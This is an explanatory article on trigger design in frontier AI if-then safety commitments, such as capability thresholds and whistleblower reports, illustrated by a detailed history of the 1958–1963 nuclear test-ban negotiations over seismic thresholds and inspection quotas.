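# Exogenous event triggers and report-driven triggers in frontier AI safety commitments

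## If-then commitments and what sets them off

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition comes true. Companies, governments and groups of states can make one without having to predict when or whether the condition will occur. Arms control negotiators considered such commitments long before AI developers did. Between 1958 and 1963, the nuclear powers negotiated over a test ban that would have let inspectors enter a country after suspicious earth tremors. In AI, a developer usually promises that if a new model turns out to have a dangerous ability, it will put stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model to the public or developing it further.

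The trigger of an if-then commitment is its condition together with the procedure for deciding that the condition has been met. It can be a measurement that everyone agreed on beforehand, or a report or accusation that someone submits. The commitment requires fairly little until the trigger fires and may require a great deal afterwards, so disputes tend to be about whether it has fired and who decides that.

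### Where the idea in AI came from

If-then commitments in AI date from September 2023, when METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* under its earlier name, ARC Evals. The paper proposed that each developer publish the level of capability it could handle safely with its existing protections, and the conditions under which it would stop deploying models or making them more capable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote the first such policy the same month.

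The phrase "if-then" comes from a different group of researchers, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they asked the major companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if specific "red-line" capabilities were found in their systems. These commitments would bridge the time until regulation was complete. They wanted public policy to work the same way, with strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

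In September 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, published the fullest early account of the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. Karnofsky called X a "tripwire" capability. His worked example was a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He described this person as college-educated but without deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and with a better than 10 percent chance of success if the model helped. A developer with such a model could release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It would also have to store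 the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The attraction was partly political, because the commitments could appeal both to people who expected the dangerous capability soon, and so expected the safeguards soon, and to people who thought it would never come, and so expected to pay for little beyond some testing. Karnofsky thought voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that the format was a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents. Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six candidate tripwires, from weapons advice to the automation of AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with at least a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100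 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks along these lines. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by the end of 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

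The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls if-then commitments a key part of these company frameworks. It defines them as conditional protocols that trigger specific responses when models reach predefined capability thresholds. This definition covers event triggers but not report-driven ones. The report treats incident reporting and whistleblower protection separately, as governance practices, although a rule that obliges a regulator to investigate complaints has the same if-then structure. The writers are cautious about whether the company frameworks work, since there are few outside assessments of compliance and no standardised external audit.

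Anthropic has since changed its policy, which was one of the founding examples. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had focused the policy on "conditional, or if-then, commitments" and had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. It replaced much of the old structure with public goals and regular risk reports. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July keeps that arrangement.

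### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs a signal, someone to measure it, a threshold, someone to certify that the signal has crossed the threshold, and a response that is then required. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks, uses a similar division. It codes the threshold separately from the testing method, the role of third parties and the action a given result requires. This is useful because a company can change one of these without changing the others.

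The signal is nearly always a proxy for the capability people worry about. The ideal test of whether a model can enable a novice to make a weapon would be to give novices the model and see whether they made one, but nobody can run that test. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes that resemble this test to varying degrees. In one of the closest, volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. In the least close, which was the most common in 2024, the model answers questions about chemistry and biology. Those questions are much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be.

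While models were failing dangerous-capability tests, developers could use the results to argue that the risk was low. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make that argument strongly, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long wet-lab trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky had anticipated this problem and suggested "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Passing would still leave some doubt about what the model could do in the world, but he proposed acting at that point as if the capability might well be present.

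Thresholds range from exact numbers to qualitative descriptions. An earlier Anthropic threshold, which METR reproduces, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results show significant help. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 report that company frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A developer can also leave a buffer by setting the threshold so that safeguards are required when a model comes near the dangerous capability, before it clearly has it.

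Measuring and certifying are separate jobs, but one organisation often does both. A laboratory can run a test while a board, an auditor or a regulator decides what the result means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 legal and policy provisions on evaluation provided for self-assessment. Thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party, some of them as an alternative to self-assessment. The leading laboratories' voluntary commitments concentrate the work further. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes laboratories that define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own standard and interpret the results.

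Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that companies' published thresholds differ so much that third parties have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that a state that wants to enforce a developer's commitment first needs a reliable way to confirm that the commitment's condition has been met, and that states currently have no such way.

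The response to a trigger can be automatic or can leave room for judgment. In 2024, OpenAI's framework barred deployment of a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and barred further development of one whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind's framework of the same year left the company to choose suitable safeguards case by case. Under an arrangement like Google's, the company must make a decision when a threshold is crossed, and it is harder for an outsider to argue afterwards that the company broke its commitment.

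### Three types of trigger

Two questions are enough to sort triggers: whether the parties set a measurable condition in advance, and whether the party bound by the commitment produces or controls the signal.

Exogenous event triggers and self-measured triggers both have a pre-set, measurable condition. The bound party supplies the signal for a self-measured trigger, but neither produces nor controls the signal for an exogenous event trigger. A report-driven trigger fires when someone submits a report, complaint or accusation.

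| Example | Pre-set and measurable? | Does the bound party control the signal? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seismic reading, taken abroad, of a possible underground explosion | Yes | No | Exogenous event |
| A training-compute figure that the developer calculates | Yes | Yes | Self-measured |
| A developer's own bioweapons test | Yes | Yes | Self-measured |
| An employee's complaint to a regulator | No | No, though an employer can discourage it | Report-driven |

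In both the seismic reading and the bioweapons test, someone compares a result with a threshold set in advance. But the developer picks the test questions, decides how hard to work at drawing out the model's best performance, and chooses when to run the test. Although a government decides whether to explode a bomb, it doesn't control the seismographs in other countries that record the blast. Those seismographs also record natural earthquakes, which no one decides to cause.

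A precise threshold for training compute can be a self-measured or an exogenous trigger, depending on who does the measuring. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. If the developer counts the operations, the trigger is self-measured. If an independent operator metered the chips and reported the total, the trigger would be exogenous because the developer would no longer supply the figure, though it would still choose how large a model to train.

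Suppose an employee tells a regulator that her company skipped a safety test. The law may say in advance who can complain and what the regulator must then do, but there is no measured threshold that her complaint has to reach. Her decision to complain sets off the trigger. Unlike a company test, the complaint doesn't come from her employer, though the employer has some influence over what she knows and what she risks by speaking.

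In the fourth combination, the trigger is report-driven but the bound party controls the signal, as it does with its own capability tests. For example, incident-reporting laws often require the developer itself to file the report, and nothing happens until someone files.

### False alarms, missed events and manipulation

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but what it is meant to detect hasn't happened. An earthquake that sends inspectors looking for a bomb is a false alarm, and so is an honest complaint from an employee who misread a test log. A capability test can produce one when a model scores well because it memorised similar questions during training, without having the underlying skill. METR warned as early as 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger "while not constantly sounding false alarms". Whether an alarm is false depends on the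 trigger's purpose. If a developer sets the threshold with a buffer to catch models approaching a dangerous capability, it is not a false alarm when such a model sets it off.

A missed event is one that should set off the trigger but doesn't. A small explosion may leave too faint a trace to detect, and an employee who sees a violation may not report it. A model may fail a test and then succeed when a user prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. For that reason, the 2023 paper by Bengio and colleagues argued that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", and called for large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a model staying below a red line.

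Some triggers miss events because of how their conditions are worded. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against a set of escalation criteria and found that gaps in the data or definitions carried through to the triggers built on them. As they read California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A theft that has not yet caused such harm would go unreported under that clause, when a response might do the most good.

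Counting either kind of error requires someone to find out later what was true. Inspectors may be able to do this by visiting the site of a tremor, but the truth can remain unknown after a capability test. In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic, applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. The following February, Anthropic still described its evidence on biological risk as ambiguous, so nobody can tell from that evidence whether its trigger fired correctly.

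Manipulation is a deliberate act that changes whether a trigger fires without changing the facts it is meant to detect. It can make a trigger fire, as when a company invents an accusation to get a rival inspected, or prevent it from firing, as when a developer runs a half-hearted test to avoid having to adopt an expensive safeguard. Honest mistakes, however large, are not manipulation. Neither is removing dangerous knowledge from a model before testing it, provided the removal is real, because this removes the danger as well as the evidence of it.

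The more burdensome the required response, the more tempted a developer is not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the company's own argument that its earlier policy had created a perverse incentive not to declare a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive does not show that anyone hid a crossing, but it makes a developer's statement that its model remains below the threshold weaker evidence than the same statement from someone who would lose nothing by reporting a crossing.

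## How earthquakes were to trigger test-ban inspections, 1958–1963

A government that secretly tests a nuclear weapon has even more reason to keep quiet than a developer whose model has crossed a threshold. In the test-ban talks with the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain therefore wanted a trigger that did not depend on the suspected government's word. If seismographs recorded a tremor that met agreed criteria, it would become an eligible event, and foreign inspectors could visit the site. The two sides eventually agreed on much of this design, but never on how many visits to allow each year.

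### Why seismographs were not enough

Explosions in the air scatter radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect. A deep underground explosion traps its debris in the rock, and only its seismic waves reach a distant observer. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record its arrival time, seismologists can calculate where it began, but they still have to work out whether an earthquake or an explosion caused it.

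In 1958 most American seismologists relied on the direction the ground first moved to tell earthquakes from explosions. Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), explains that an explosion pushes outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake usually pulls inward on some of them. A clear inward movement at one station could therefore show that an event was an earthquake. Outward movements at every station did not prove an explosion, because the stations might all have been on the sides where an earthquake pushed. Background noise could also hide the first movement.

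Nobody had much experience detecting underground nuclear tests. The United States had fired only one deep underground, a 1957 explosion in Nevada called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). A station in Alaska, about 3,700 kilometres away, recorded it. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the station's record for that day contains numerous other signals of about the same size. Around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves comparable to Rainier's.

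Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in July and August 1958, at the Conference of Experts, to design a monitoring system. They recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. Among earthquakes on land that produced signals as large as a 5-kiloton explosion, the posts were to identify about 90 percent as natural. That would leave 20 to 100 unidentified events a year. The Soviet scientists favoured the low figure and the Americans the high one.

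Inspections were proposed for these remaining events because only radioactive debris could prove conclusively that an explosion had occurred. Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that inspectors would search the area for recently used shafts and tunnels or signs of test equipment, and might drill many hundreds of feet for a sample if their suspicions were strong enough. Even at Rainier, where investigators knew exactly where the bomb had gone off, they took more than two months to find radioactive material.

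The Western scientists first suggested that inspections should follow automatically from any suspicious, unexplained signal above a given size. The Soviet scientists objected, time ran short, and the final report said only that the international control organisation "can send an inspection group". The West read this as a duty to inspect every unidentified event. The Soviet Union wanted the control commission to vote on each case, with a veto for each member, which would have let Moscow block any inspection.

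They also disagreed about who should run the instruments. The Soviet delegation wanted to rely partly on existing seismic stations. The Western scientists answered that a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in a seismograph, so that it recorded an outward movement as an inward one. If Soviet crews alone had supplied the readings, inspections of Soviet territory would have depended on the Soviet Union's own measurements, however exact the criteria.

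### Technical Working Group II

The 1958 agreement did not last long. That October the United States conducted another series of underground tests, Hardtack II, and American seismologists concluded from the records that they had overestimated the signal from a small explosion. A bomb that shakes the ground less than expected resembles a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that the Geneva network would reach its 90 percent standard at about 20 kilotons rather than 5.

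The Soviet government refused for months to consider the new data. It finally sent scientists to a meeting in November and December 1959, called Technical Working Group II, where the two delegations looked at the same explosions and drew opposite conclusions. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reconstructs the argument from the verbatim records. The Americans related magnitude *M* to yield *Y*, in kilotons, by

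*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*,

while the Soviet scientists, who left out readings they considered unreliable, preferred

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

A 1-kiloton explosion therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 under one formula and 4.2 under the other. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as large as such an explosion, while the Soviet delegation's final estimate was 3,000. Every scientist at the meeting took his own country's side, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and he thinks the Americans' concern about detection was genuine.

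The meeting was also supposed to settle which events inspectors could visit. On 3 December the Soviet delegation proposed criteria under which an unidentified event would count as an earthquake if it lay beneath a densely populated area or deeper than anyone could have drilled. They wanted to allow inspections only of events that showed signs of an explosion. The Americans replied that seismologists knew of no such signs, and that the Soviet criteria would have classified Blanca and Logan, two of the Hardtack II nuclear tests, as earthquakes. The American draft of 11 December made an event eligible for inspection unless the readings showed that it was natural.

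Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, complained that this turned selection "topsy turvy", because most recorded events would remain under suspicion. The Americans agreed that they would, but said that the state of knowledge allowed nothing better. A rule that missed two known nuclear explosions could hardly deter anyone, but the American rule would have exposed the Soviet Union to inspection mainly because it had many earthquakes. The group broke up on 18 December without agreeing on criteria, and each delegation attached its own views to a short procedural report.

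### The definition of magnitude 4.75

In January 1960 the Eisenhower administration looked for a way to proceed without those criteria. Acting Secretary of State Douglas Dillon described the approach to the British foreign secretary in a letter of 6 January, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram 5162 to London* (1960). The treaty would ban only underground tests above a certain size, stated as a seismic magnitude instead of a yield in kilotons. The two sides would then not have to agree on how to convert between magnitude and yield, or argue about explosions muffled in large cavities.

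Two days later George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, presented a definition to the senior officials responsible for test-ban policy. *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*, written by a member of Kistiakowsky's staff, includes the full text as an attachment. An event would qualify if it reached magnitude 4.75 under the following procedure.

1. Take the control posts that recorded the event clearly and were more than 16 degrees of arc away, or about 1,800 kilometres. A clear record was one in which the wave was three times as large as the noise in the preceding few minutes. The drafters had not yet chosen the maximum distance, which would lie somewhere between 36 and 90 degrees.
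2. At each post, measure *A*, half the largest peak-to-trough swing in the first three cycles of the P-wave, and *T*, the time in seconds from that peak to the next. Look up *G*, the magnification of the seismograph, and *Q*, a correction for distance.
3. Combine these into a magnitude. In the 1956 formula of the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter, on which Kistiakowsky's group based its scale, this is *m* = log₁₀(*A*/*GT*) + *Q*, with *A* in microns (thousandths of a millimetre).
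4. If the result exceeds 4.75 at half or more of these posts, the event has a magnitude of 4.75 or more.

At a post 20 degrees away, for instance, *Q* is 6.05, so a wave with a period of one second that moved the ground about 0.05 microns would give a magnitude of 4.75. At 90 degrees, where *Q* is 7.03, about a tenth of that movement would give the same magnitude.

The half-the-posts rule meant that one badly placed or faulty seismograph could not determine the result. The rule excluded posts where noise drowned out the signal. The definition also ignored the cause of the tremor, so a seismologist could apply it without taking a side on any issue that had divided the working group. Kistiakowsky expected even Soviet scientists to accept it, apart from "minor quibbles".

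The magnitude threshold was less exact as a limit on bombs. The measured magnitude of a given explosion could vary by 0.1 to 0.2 units, or about 25 percent of its yield. Kistiakowsky's group thought that a government could work up through smaller explosions and then confidently test at half the permitted yield.

### The table

Kistiakowsky also handed out a table estimating what the control system would find in the Soviet Union in an average year. Each row gives the number of events above the magnitude in the first column.

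| Magnitude | Equivalent yield (kilotons) | Earthquakes | Unidentified, worldwide network | Unidentified, stations only in US and USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 110 | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| 5.00 | 43 | 59 | 8 | 27 |
| 4.75 | 19 | 105 | 25 | 70 |
| 4.50 | 8 | 185 | 95 | 150 |
| 4.25 | 3.3 | 335 | 245 | 300 |
| 4.00 | 1.45 | 580 | 490 | 545 |

Lowering the threshold from magnitude 5.00 to 4.25 increases the number of earthquakes nearly sixfold and the number of unidentified events about thirtyfold, since weaker signals are harder to tell apart. Fedorov's complaint about the American criteria was therefore correct for small events but not for large ones. Confining the stations to the two superpowers raises the number of unidentified events from 8 to 27 at magnitude 5.00, from 25 to 70 at 4.75, and from 245 to 300 at 4.25. The missing stations mattered most in China, which borders some of the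 most earthquake-prone parts of the Soviet Union. The United States did not recognise the Chinese government, and American officials doubted that it would accept control posts.

These were rough estimates. Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had made preliminary calculations, and Kistiakowsky's group had cut all the resulting figures by a quarter to match an Air Force assumption about the Soviet share of the world's earthquakes. The group warned that the counts at lower magnitudes could be wrong by a factor of two.

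The yields are for a bomb packed into the same kind of rock as in the Rainier test. They are close to those given by a formula that Richards and Zavales attribute to the American seismologist Carl Romney, *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*. Later measurements showed that magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 at the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later tested, so the same magnitude limit would have allowed the United States explosions about four times as large. Kistiakowsky suspected a similar disparity for a different reason. He told the officials that if the Soviet Union followed its own interpretation of the Hardtack data, it could test nothing above 2 kilotons, while the United States would feel free to test at 10 or more.

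His group chose 4.75 as a compromise. A higher threshold would have legalised larger explosions and left little reason to build a control system. A lower one would have required more inspections and given a cheat more reason to hide explosions in cavities. The figure also matched the Blanca test, which had produced real instrument readings. But Kistiakowsky told the meeting that the choice was not purely technical, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, preferred 5.00 but could accept 4.75. He asked whether they were discussing adequate safeguards or "elbow room" for American weapons tests, and Dillon answered that they could move the threshold somewhat to allow for elbow room.

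### Ten percent, twenty percent or ten

A threshold determined which events counted, but not how many of them inspectors would visit. Kistiakowsky's paper offered three rules for events above 4.75.

| Rule | Calculation | Inspections a year in the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of located events | 10% of 105 | about 10 |
| 20 percent of unidentified events | 20% of 25 to 70 | 5 to 14 |
| Fixed quota | None | 10 |

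A percentage protected both sides against bad estimates and unusual years. If 210 earthquakes struck the Soviet Union in a year instead of 105, the 10 percent rule would give 21 inspections, while the quota would still give 10. A percentage of unidentified events also gave the Soviet government a reason to cooperate, since it could reduce the number of inspections by helping to improve the instruments or by persuading China to accept stations. Bringing the unidentified count down from 70 to 25 would have cut the inspections from 14 to 5. The 10 percent rule gave it no such reason, because a located earthquake would still count after seismologists had identified it.

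A fixed quota was easier to negotiate, apply and explain to the public. Everyone would know in advance how many inspectors to expect, and the number would not depend on criteria that the scientists had failed to agree on. The Soviet Union already favoured a quota, which the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had first suggested. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* with the president records that when Eisenhower's advisers first discussed Macmillan's suggestion, they objected that they knew too little about what the system could detect to set a realistic ceiling.

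According to Kistiakowsky's paper, the percentage rules were technically safer, especially the 10 percent rule, but a quota would deter cheating about equally well. All three rules produced roughly the same number of inspections. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, remarked that after "all these complex calculations" they were back at the ten inspections the British foreign secretary had proposed. Dillon pointed out that the British had meant ten for a ban on all tests, while these ten would cover only events above about 20 kilotons.

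On 12 January Gates presented a rival plan. The Pentagon's staff objected that all three rules set the number of inspections "arbitrarily", with no proper relation to the scientific facts. They proposed raising the threshold to 5.00 and making every unidentified event above it eligible for inspection. According to the table, that meant 8 inspections a year with a worldwide network, or 27 without stations in other countries. If the Soviet Union rejected the American criteria, inspectors would be entitled to visit half of all detected events above 5.00, or about 30 a year.

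The Pentagon's rule rested on the principle that every large unexplained event should be inspected. This was practical only because the higher threshold excluded most events. With a threshold of 4.75, the same rule would have required 25 to 70 inspections. The higher threshold also meant that the treaty would permit explosions of up to about 43 kilotons, and the Pentagon's paper listed leaving room for American development tests among its aims.

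Keeny answered that inspectors could deter violations without visiting every suspicious event, because a government would need a series of secret tests to become a real threat. Seismologists could also use evidence too uncertain for formal criteria, which he thought would at least halve the number of events worth suspecting. American intelligence could then help narrow down which events to inspect. He added that combining a high threshold with the highest possible level of inspection would give the Soviet Union a particularly good opportunity to question American motives.

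### What the United States proposed in February 1960

The State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960) contains an instruction for the delegation in Geneva that officials had drafted by 19 January. The instruction kept the threshold of 4.75 and offered two rules. If the Soviet Union accepted the American criteria, inspectors would visit 20 percent of the unidentified events. If not, they would visit 10 percent of all events that the system located, a rule the officials described as a "way around this difficulty".

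The solution was to drop the question Technical Working Group II had failed to resolve, whether an event looked like an earthquake. Locating an event only required the stations' readings to agree on where the waves had come from. The drawback was that the pool would include some 80 events a year that American seismologists could already identify as natural. If inspectors had visited a random tenth of the pool, they would have spent most of their time on ordinary earthquakes. The rule therefore made sense only if the inspecting side could choose which events to visit.

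The proposal that Ambassador James Wadsworth presented in Geneva on 11 February did let the Soviet Union choose between two formulas, and its percentages were higher. According to Jacobson and Stein, he asked for inspections of 30 percent of unidentified events if the Soviet Union accepted the American criteria, and 20 percent of located events if it did not. He estimated that either formula would result in about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, with control posts initially only in the territories of the three nuclear powers. Using the January table, 30 percent of 70 unidentified events and 20 percent of 105 located events are both 21. This match suggests that officials started from a target of about twenty and chose the percentages to fit.

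Wadsworth was also willing to express the quota as a number, provided that it was revised at least once a year by applying the agreed percentage to the previous period's events. On the same day, a reporter asked Eisenhower whether the delegation would propose a specific threshold. He replied that it was "a subject for negotiation" but would eventually have to go back to the technical experts (Eisenhower, 1960, *The President's News Conference*).

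The Soviet Union answered on 16 February with its own temporary criteria. Inspectors could visit an event if the stations had narrowed its location to an area of 200 square kilometres. They could not visit if the event was more than 60 kilometres deep, if it lay under the ocean and produced no sound waves in the water, or if within 48 hours the evidence showed that it was a foreshock or aftershock of an earthquake. In March the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 threshold, on condition that all sides also temporarily stopped testing below it.

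The number of inspections remained unsettled. A US briefing paper from 1960, in the document collection of the organisation ICAAD, describes the Soviet criteria as "generally acceptable" but rejects a quota "based on a purely political decision". The American position was also becoming harder to derive from the table. The State Department's *Draft Paper with Eisenhower’s Revisions* (1960), dated 23 March, would have applied the quota to events both above and below the threshold, so the quota would no longer have depended only on the count above 4.75.

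Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were due to discuss the quota at a summit in Paris. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

### From twenty inspections to seven

The Kennedy administration returned to the threshold plan in 1961. Its draft treaty allowed 12 to 20 inspections a year, depending on the number of unidentified events, but the Soviet Union would accept only three, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, and the Geneva conference ended in January 1962.

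In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it, which was encouraging for monitoring a ban. But P-waves turned out to travel at different speeds under different regions, so seismologists who used the standard methods misjudged both the depth and the location. They placed Gnome about 130 kilometres deep, when its true depth was about 350 metres, and the real site lay outside the 200-square-kilometre area around their estimate. The Soviet criteria of 1960 would therefore have ruled out an inspection of a real nuclear explosion. Corrections for local rock could fix such errors, but only in regions where somebody had already worked them out.

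In March 1962 American and British experts gave their assessment in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). Western stations outside the Soviet Union could detect events there down to about magnitude 4.75 and locate them to within 10 to 20 kilometres. They could not identify shallow earthquakes except very large ones, and the experts saw no prospect of proving by seismic means alone that an event was an explosion. If outside stations were to trigger inspections, the governments would need objective criteria for which events were eligible and "a mechanism for certifying" that an event met them.

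Later that year American researchers found that they had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes. Richards and Zavales report that the estimate had relied on records from 1932 and 1936, which suggested about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Better data gave about 40, of which perhaps 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. In August the United States and Britain offered a complete ban with no threshold and said they would need fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 in the earlier draft.

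After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and Kennedy asked for eight to ten. Their representatives met in New York in January 1963, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* includes an American outline of how inspections would work. It divided the job among several parties:

- Seismic stations would record and locate events.
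- An official called the Executive Officer of the Control System would certify which events were eligible under agreed criteria.
- The United States and Britain would choose among the certified events in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union would choose among those in their territories.
- The host government would raise no objection to an inspection unless the quota had run out.

The criteria mostly concerned location. The Executive Officer would strike out events that were too deep, lay under the deep ocean or belonged to a sequence of earthquakes, as in the Soviet list of 1960. He would not need to judge which of the remaining events looked suspicious, because the side that had the suspicions would choose which to inspect. That side could choose only places where the instruments had recorded something. The outline brought the two sides' criteria closer to agreement than anything in Technical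 Working Group II had, although an error in estimated depth like the one at Gnome could still have excluded an explosion from inspection.

The two sides also disagreed about how many sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to put on Soviet territory. These would replace foreign-staffed control posts while protecting the readings from tampering. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted more. The number of inspections was a larger obstacle. Kennedy eventually lowered his demand to seven a year, but the Soviet Union stayed at three.

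### Espionage and arbitrary numbers

One of the Soviet Union's two main objections to the American figures was that inspectors would spy, and the American plans gave it reason to think so. The 1963 outline provided for low-level flights, ground searches and possibly drilling across 700 to 800 square kilometres for each inspection. Jacobson and Stein report that the Central Intelligence Agency had favoured any move that might make Soviet society more open. But the Americans also offered to let Soviet observers monitor the work, accept safeguards on the inspectors' journey and make special arrangements for sensitive areas. Scoville concluded from the 1958 talks that the Soviet delegation was trying to keep foreigners out of politically sensitive places, not to preserve an opportunity for secret tests.

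The espionage objection explains why the Soviet Union wanted few inspections, since every visit exposed another part of the country, but not why it would accept three but refuse five.

The other objection was that the American numbers were arbitrary. Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative to the United Nations, told the Americans in January 1963 that their earlier quota "had no foundation" and that they had shown this by cutting it in half. When he asked how additional automatic stations would change the number of inspections, William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted there was an exact relationship and said that political judgments came into play.

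Fedorenko was right that nobody had derived the American number from seismology, but the cut was not evidence of bad faith, because the United States had far fewer earthquakes to check and so had good reason to ask for fewer inspections. The Soviet figure had no better basis, and it had not changed with the evidence. Foster's practical objection to it was that an inspecting government would have to keep one visit in reserve until almost the end of the year, leaving only two to use before then.

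The percentages of February 1960 could not have settled the dispute either. Twenty percent of the 40 earthquakes in the revised estimate is eight inspections, close to what Kennedy wanted, while 30 percent of the 10 to 15 unidentified events is three to five, close to what Khrushchev offered. Both counts include only events above magnitude 4.75, but the treaty under discussion in 1963 had no threshold. There were about 170 Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 according to the revised data, and 20 percent of those would be 34 inspections.

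Seismologists could estimate how many events would occur and how many would remain unexplained, but not how likely discovery had to be to deter a government from cheating, how much harm a few small secret tests would do, or how much foreign access was worth accepting to prevent them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, describes the figures of three and seven inspections as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept. The record supports him, and it suggests that domestic politics further limited what each government could accept. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but according to the National Academies, neither leader apparently felt secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that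 he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three.

Even agreeing on five inspections might not have produced a treaty, because the governments had not settled how inspectors would carry out their visits, and Kennedy still needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three, saying that the West would use inspections for espionage, and announced that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, completed later that month, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspections, because each side could monitor those environments with its own equipment.

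Seismology later removed much of the uncertainty that the inspections were meant to resolve. In 1959 Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, it was clear that the true number was about zero. By then the nuclear powers had moved their tests underground, and they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the negotiations failed.

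## Instrument data and accusations as grounds for treaty inspections

Governments did not agree on the text of a ban covering underground tests until 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of every size, so it needs no magnitude threshold. It also sets no annual quota of inspections. A government that suspected another of testing would have to request an inspection, support the request with instrument data and win a vote.

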